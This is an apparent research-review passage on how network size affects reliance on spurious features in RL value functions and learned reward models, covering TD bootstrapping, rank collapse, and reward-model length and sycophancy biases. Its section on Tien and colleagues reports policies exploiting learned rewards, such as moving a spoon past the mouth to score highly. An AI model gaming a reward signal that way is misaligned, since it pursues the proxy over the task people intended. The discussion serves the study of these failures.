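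| minority group: waterbirds on land | holding a key when every chest is already open |
| worst-group error | error in the type of situation where the value estimate is worst |

Keys are only partly comparable to the backgrounds in bird images. A key helped the agent open chests in training, whereas the background never made a bird a waterbird. A classifier can therefore ignore the background, but a value function that ignored keys would be wrong in most situations. The value function has to make a key's value depend on whether there is a chest. The wall in CoinRun is more like a background, because it never contributed to the reward.

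### A thousand situations with a key

Suppose an agent holds a key in 1,000 training situations. In 950 of them, a chest remains and the future reward is 1. In the other 50, there is no chest and the future reward is 0. The table compares three rules the value function could learn, ignoring discounting.

| Rule | Mean squared error in training | Value in a new situation with a chest | Value in a new situation without a chest |
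|---|---|---|---|
| a key is always worth 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a key is worth 1, with the 50 exceptions memorized | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a key is worth 1 only if there is a chest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first rule uses the average reward, which is the best single estimate under squared error. Memorizing the exceptions removes the training error but makes the estimate for a new situation without a chest slightly worse.

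The last two rules have the same training error, so which one the model learns depends on the implicit bias of the training algorithm. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the minimum-norm argument also applies to squared error. When a linear model has more inputs than examples, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the smallest-norm solution that fits the examples exactly.

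If the network can reliably detect whether a chest remains, the chest rule leaves nothing to memorize and the key rule leaves 50 situations, so the chest rule should take less capacity. If the network gets this wrong in 8% of situations, the chest rule leaves about 80 exceptions and loses its advantage. At 4%, it leaves 40 and takes less capacity again. A larger network could therefore switch to the right rule by getting better at recognizing chests, but extra room for memorizing would not cause the switch.

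Training can also settle on a mixture. Let the network give the key a value of $a$ and the chest an additional value of $b$, and correct whatever error remains by memorizing. In the linear model from the 2020 theory, the squared norm is then about

$$a^2 + b^2 + \frac{950(1-a-b)^2 + 50a^2}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where a larger $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ makes memorizing cheaper. The value of a key in a new situation without a chest is $a$. The norm is smallest at $a = 0.14$ when $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is 10, and at $a = 0.32$ when it is 50. Even with a clearly visible chest, then, cheap memorizing leaves some value attached to the key. With 200 exceptions among the 1,000 situations, the second figure falls to 0.16. These sums compare cheap with expensive memorizing and not small with large networks, because $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ stays fixed in that model as parameters are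 added.

### Targets that move

The example assumes that each situation has a known future reward. Many value functions learn from something less reliable. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target for a situation is

$$y = r + \gamma \bar{V}(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\bar{V}$ is a recent copy of the network itself. Using the network's own estimates as targets is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the reward that actually followed, known as the Monte Carlo return.

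Bootstrapping spreads the network's mistakes into other training targets, whereas misclassifying one bird in Waterbirds doesn't change the label of another. Suppose the network wrongly gives a value of 1 to holding a key in a maze with no chests left, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target for the situation one step before the agent picks up that key is then 0.99, and the target one step earlier moves towards 0.98.

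In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide to control simulated robots. Each network learned a Q-function, which estimates the value of each action in a given situation. Larger networks had lower error on both the agent's training data and held-out data. The researchers saw no sign of the usual overfitting, and their explanation is that TD learning rarely fits its targets fully at any network size because the targets keep changing. The minimum-norm argument compares solutions that fit every target, so it applies less here.

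For small networks, increasing the number of examples per update lowered training error but could raise error on held-out data. To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first one's targets, without letting the second network affect those targets. When the first network was small, even a large second network had high held-out error. The small networks' poor targets were therefore a bigger problem than their limited capacity to fit them.

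This is encouraging for larger value networks, but the held-out data came from the same distribution as the training data. The average error on that data could hide a large error on keys without chests, just as average accuracy hides errors on waterbirds in forests.

### Too little sharing between situations, or too much

An update that lowers the value of a key in one maze without chests should ideally lower it in other mazes without chests. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured this spillover by how closely the gradients for two examples align. TD learning easily produced networks with little spillover that generalized poorly, while supervised learning seemed to have the opposite effect.

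*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bias towards memorization that arises early in training, when the targets don't yet reflect the overall structure of the value function. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares the updates of TD-trained networks to those of a lookup table. Networks trained directly to improve a policy generalized more between situations than TD-trained networks did. A value network could therefore treat the 50 exceptions as isolated cases even if it never fitted all 1,000 targets exactly.

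One proposed remedy is to train a new network on the finished value function, whose estimates no longer change. This might help the new network find patterns that the first one learned piecemeal. But if the finished function overvalues keys in most situations without chests, the new network will probably overvalue them too.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite fault, in which value networks come to represent different situations too similarly. They collected the features from the network's last hidden layer in a matrix and calculated its singular values, $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_d$, where $d$ is the number of features. Each singular value measures how much the features vary in one direction. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

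$$s_1 + \dots + s_k \;\geq\; 0.99\,(s_1 + \dots + s_d)$$

This is roughly the number of directions the network really uses.

When networks were trained on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, the rank of their 512 learned features often fell to between 20 and 100. Performance generally fell with the rank, and four times as much data did not prevent the collapse. The collapse also occurred when the researchers restarted the network from random parameters at each round of fitting. It disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, so they identify bootstrapping as the cause.

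A large value network can thus have much less usable capacity than expected from its parameter count. If its features barely distinguish situations with a chest from those without, it can do little better than give every key a value of 0.95. Refitting the last layer would not help, because the features would lack the information needed to tell these situations apart.

The two faults are compatible, since the bias towards memorization arises early in training, while Kumar and colleagues saw the rank fall after an initial period of learning. The collapse in rank may also be less severe in current networks, because Fu and colleagues used newer designs that earlier work had shown to keep improving at large sizes.

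### An agent that makes its own data

A classifier's mistakes don't change the photographs it learns from, but an agent that overvalues keys will collect more of them, including useless ones, and each useless key adds a training target of 0. If half of the agent's situations with a key lacked a chest, even an agent that gives every key the same value would lower that value from 0.95 to 0.5. Overvaluation can therefore correct itself if learning continues and the environment includes mazes with more keys than chests.

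Undervaluation is harder to correct. An agent that gives no value to a coin in the middle of a level has little reason to approach it, so it may rarely find out that the coin brings a reward.

Neither kind of correction was possible in the keys-and-chests test, because Langosco and colleagues did not let the agents learn in the test mazes. Brown and Young's agents kept learning, but the old features never appeared without a reward in their later mazes.

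A wrong value also matters only as far as it affects what the agent does. In Q-learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so an overvalued key attracts it directly. An actor-critic agent does not use its value function to choose actions, so the high value that the CoinRun critic gave the wall did not stop the agent from going through it. Some methods for training language models, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no value function. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

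The policy and the value function can also interfere when they share a network. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels of the Procgen games, which include CoinRun. In most games, agents trained on more levels had less accurate value functions but scored higher on new levels. The paper argues that predicting value accurately can require features specific to the training levels, and that these features harm the policy. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because adding levels makes values harder to fit and also gives the policy more to learn from. But using separate networks improved performance on new levels, which supports the explanation.

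### Size and misleading observations

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether larger reinforcement learners rely more on misleading features, but they tested policies, not value functions. They began with an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog* and relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer, which change as the player advances. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training score. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

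The researchers then built tasks in which each observation had two parts. One part showed the state of the environment in the same way in every level, and the other showed it in a way specific to each level. A policy could use either part in training, but only the first was useful in a new level.

In a linear control task, adding layers or width reduced the gap between training and test performance. The extra layers did not let the network represent any new policies, so the improvement must have come from which solution gradient descent reached. In simulated control tasks with nonlinear networks, greater width or depth often helped, but the effect depended on the task and the activation function. Larger fully connected networks also did better on new CoinRun levels.

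These results count against a general rule that larger networks rely more on spurious features. But in Song and colleagues' tasks, the misleading part changed from level to level, so training on several levels provided evidence against any one way of using it. CoinRun's training levels provide no such evidence, because the wall is always beside the coin. Song and colleagues' experiments are therefore more informative about memorizing particular levels than about a stable link between a feature and reward. They also left open whether larger networks would help in Q-learning.

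### Reward models and the length of answers

Learned reward models are the closest link between the two fields. Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. With scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that people prefer answer $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

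Training the reward model is ordinary classification, with the preferred answer as the label. Its scores are then used as the reward for training a language model, so any mistakes in those scores become part of what the language model is trained to maximize.

Length is the best-known spurious feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward models have responded to length independently of quality since this method was first used on language models. Other cues include agreement with the user, confident wording and an answer's position in a list.

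Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for one pass over 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The models tended to rely less on length and formatting as model size and the amount of data grew. Longer answers get more votes on average, but the models' scores followed length more closely than the votes did.

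The researchers split their validation pairs into those where people had preferred the longer answer and those, the minority, where they had preferred the shorter one. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on the first group and 57% on the second. A model that chose only by length would have scored 100% and 0%, so the models were already using more than length. With more training, accuracy kept rising on the second group and remained stable on the first. The models learned from the minority examples without repeated passes over the data, which could have let them memorize those examples.

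*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models, including two built from Qwen3 language models using the same training procedure.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| agreement with a user's wrong answer | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| correlation between length and reward | 0.465 | 0.296 |
| accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
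| accuracy when the correct answer is concise | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| accuracy when the correct answer is verbose | 67.5% | 71.0% |

The larger model did better in every row, but verbosity lowered its accuracy more, by 13.9 points compared with 11.8 for the smaller model. The larger model's error rate nearly doubled, from 15.1% to 29.0%, while the smaller model's rose by a factor of about 1.6. The correlation between length and reward covers answers to many different prompts and may partly reflect real differences in quality.

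Both models penalize long correct answers in this test, although the usual complaint is that reward models favor long answers. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data curated to remove that preference. An older model trained without this correction had the opposite bias. The training procedure could also matter more than size. Two reward models built from 8-billion-parameter Llama models agreed with wrong users 30.8% and 58.3% of the time.

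### Which reward biases are easy to remove

Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction removed much of the length bias. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal features for verbose and concise correct answers, which gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the features $h$ of every answer:

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

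For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this correction raised accuracy on verbose answers from 71.0% to 81.4% and barely changed accuracy on concise ones. Like last-layer retraining, it shows that the model already had the information it needed but weighted it badly.

The same method did not work well for agreement with the user, because it often made the model less willing to agree with users whether they were right or wrong. Agreement, like a key, is valuable only in some situations, in this case when the user is right. Removing a feature works only when the model should always ignore it.

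Even length is sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two methods for reducing reliance on length also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people preferred longer answers, the failure rate more than doubled.

### When a policy optimizes the reward model

A classifier's errors don't change which images it is tested on, but a reward model's errors can change what a policy does, because the policy is trained to get high scores. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how much this matters with simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts at a task, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

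| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the recorded attempts at the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy could score higher by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. On all three tasks, the reward model scored this kind of failed policy above a policy trained on the true reward. Testing on comparisons from the original data had not revealed the problem, because the reward model was highly accurate on them.

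Tien and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model and measured its distance from the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent. On the kinds of situations in the preference data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 versus 0.233). On situations reached during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.707 versus 0.598).

This is the clearest evidence that extra capacity can make a learned reward worse where it matters, but it comes from one comparison between very small networks. The effect of size on policy performance was mixed. With the large dataset, larger networks did better on the feeding task. On the reaching task, increasing the size helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest. With a dataset of only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse.

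The way in which training uses the scores matters too. GRPO adjusts each answer's score $r_i$ by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A bias that adds the same amount to every answer in the group cancels out. But if two answers are equally good and the longer one scores 0.02 more, their adjusted scores are +1 and −1, the same as if the difference were 0.20. A larger reward model that relies one-tenth as much on length would therefore apply the same pressure toward longer answers in this case. Its smaller bias helps only when the answers also differ in quality.

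### The best case for larger networks

A larger network should help most when training keeps supplying new exceptions. In the example with 1,000 keys, giving every key the same value leaves a mean squared error of 0.0475. A network that gets within 0.01 of the best possible error must therefore value many of the exceptions differently from the other keys. If it never encounters the same situation twice, it cannot do this by memorizing the exceptions, so it has to use whether a chest is present.

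The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about training that stops short of the optimum leads to a similar conclusion about policies. The theorem does not include network size, but a larger network could help by getting closer to the optimum.

The results from *WorldPM* fit this case well, since its models trained on each comparison once and the larger ones relied less on length. The models also started from pretrained language models, which probably made the quality of an answer easier to recognize. For a value network to benefit in the same way, its targets would have to become accurate, its features would have to distinguish different situations, and the reward would have to be correct in the exceptional ones. If the agent were wrongly rewarded for collecting useless keys, a better fit would only reinforce the mistake.

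### The best case for harm

The risk is greatest when the exceptions are few, training repeats them many times and the core feature is hard to recognize. A larger value network could then memorize the 50 situations without a chest and give a key its full value everywhere else. Weighting those situations more heavily might not help, because the weighting loses its influence once the network fits every target. A smaller network with the same weighting might do better, as in the 2020 image experiments.

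The harm would grow if learning stopped before the agent encountered many new exceptions, or if a policy then strongly optimized the learned value or reward. Tien and colleagues' larger reward model had this weakness. It looked better on the original data but worse on the situations the policy reached. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, there are no exceptions to memorize, so this argument gives no reason to expect size to hurt or help. The outcome would depend on whether a larger network learns the coin or the wall more easily.

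New feedback on the policy's current behavior could supply the missing exceptions. In the feeding task, people could compare a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head, which the original recordings rarely showed. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting preferences interactively, but they tried this only in a preliminary experiment.
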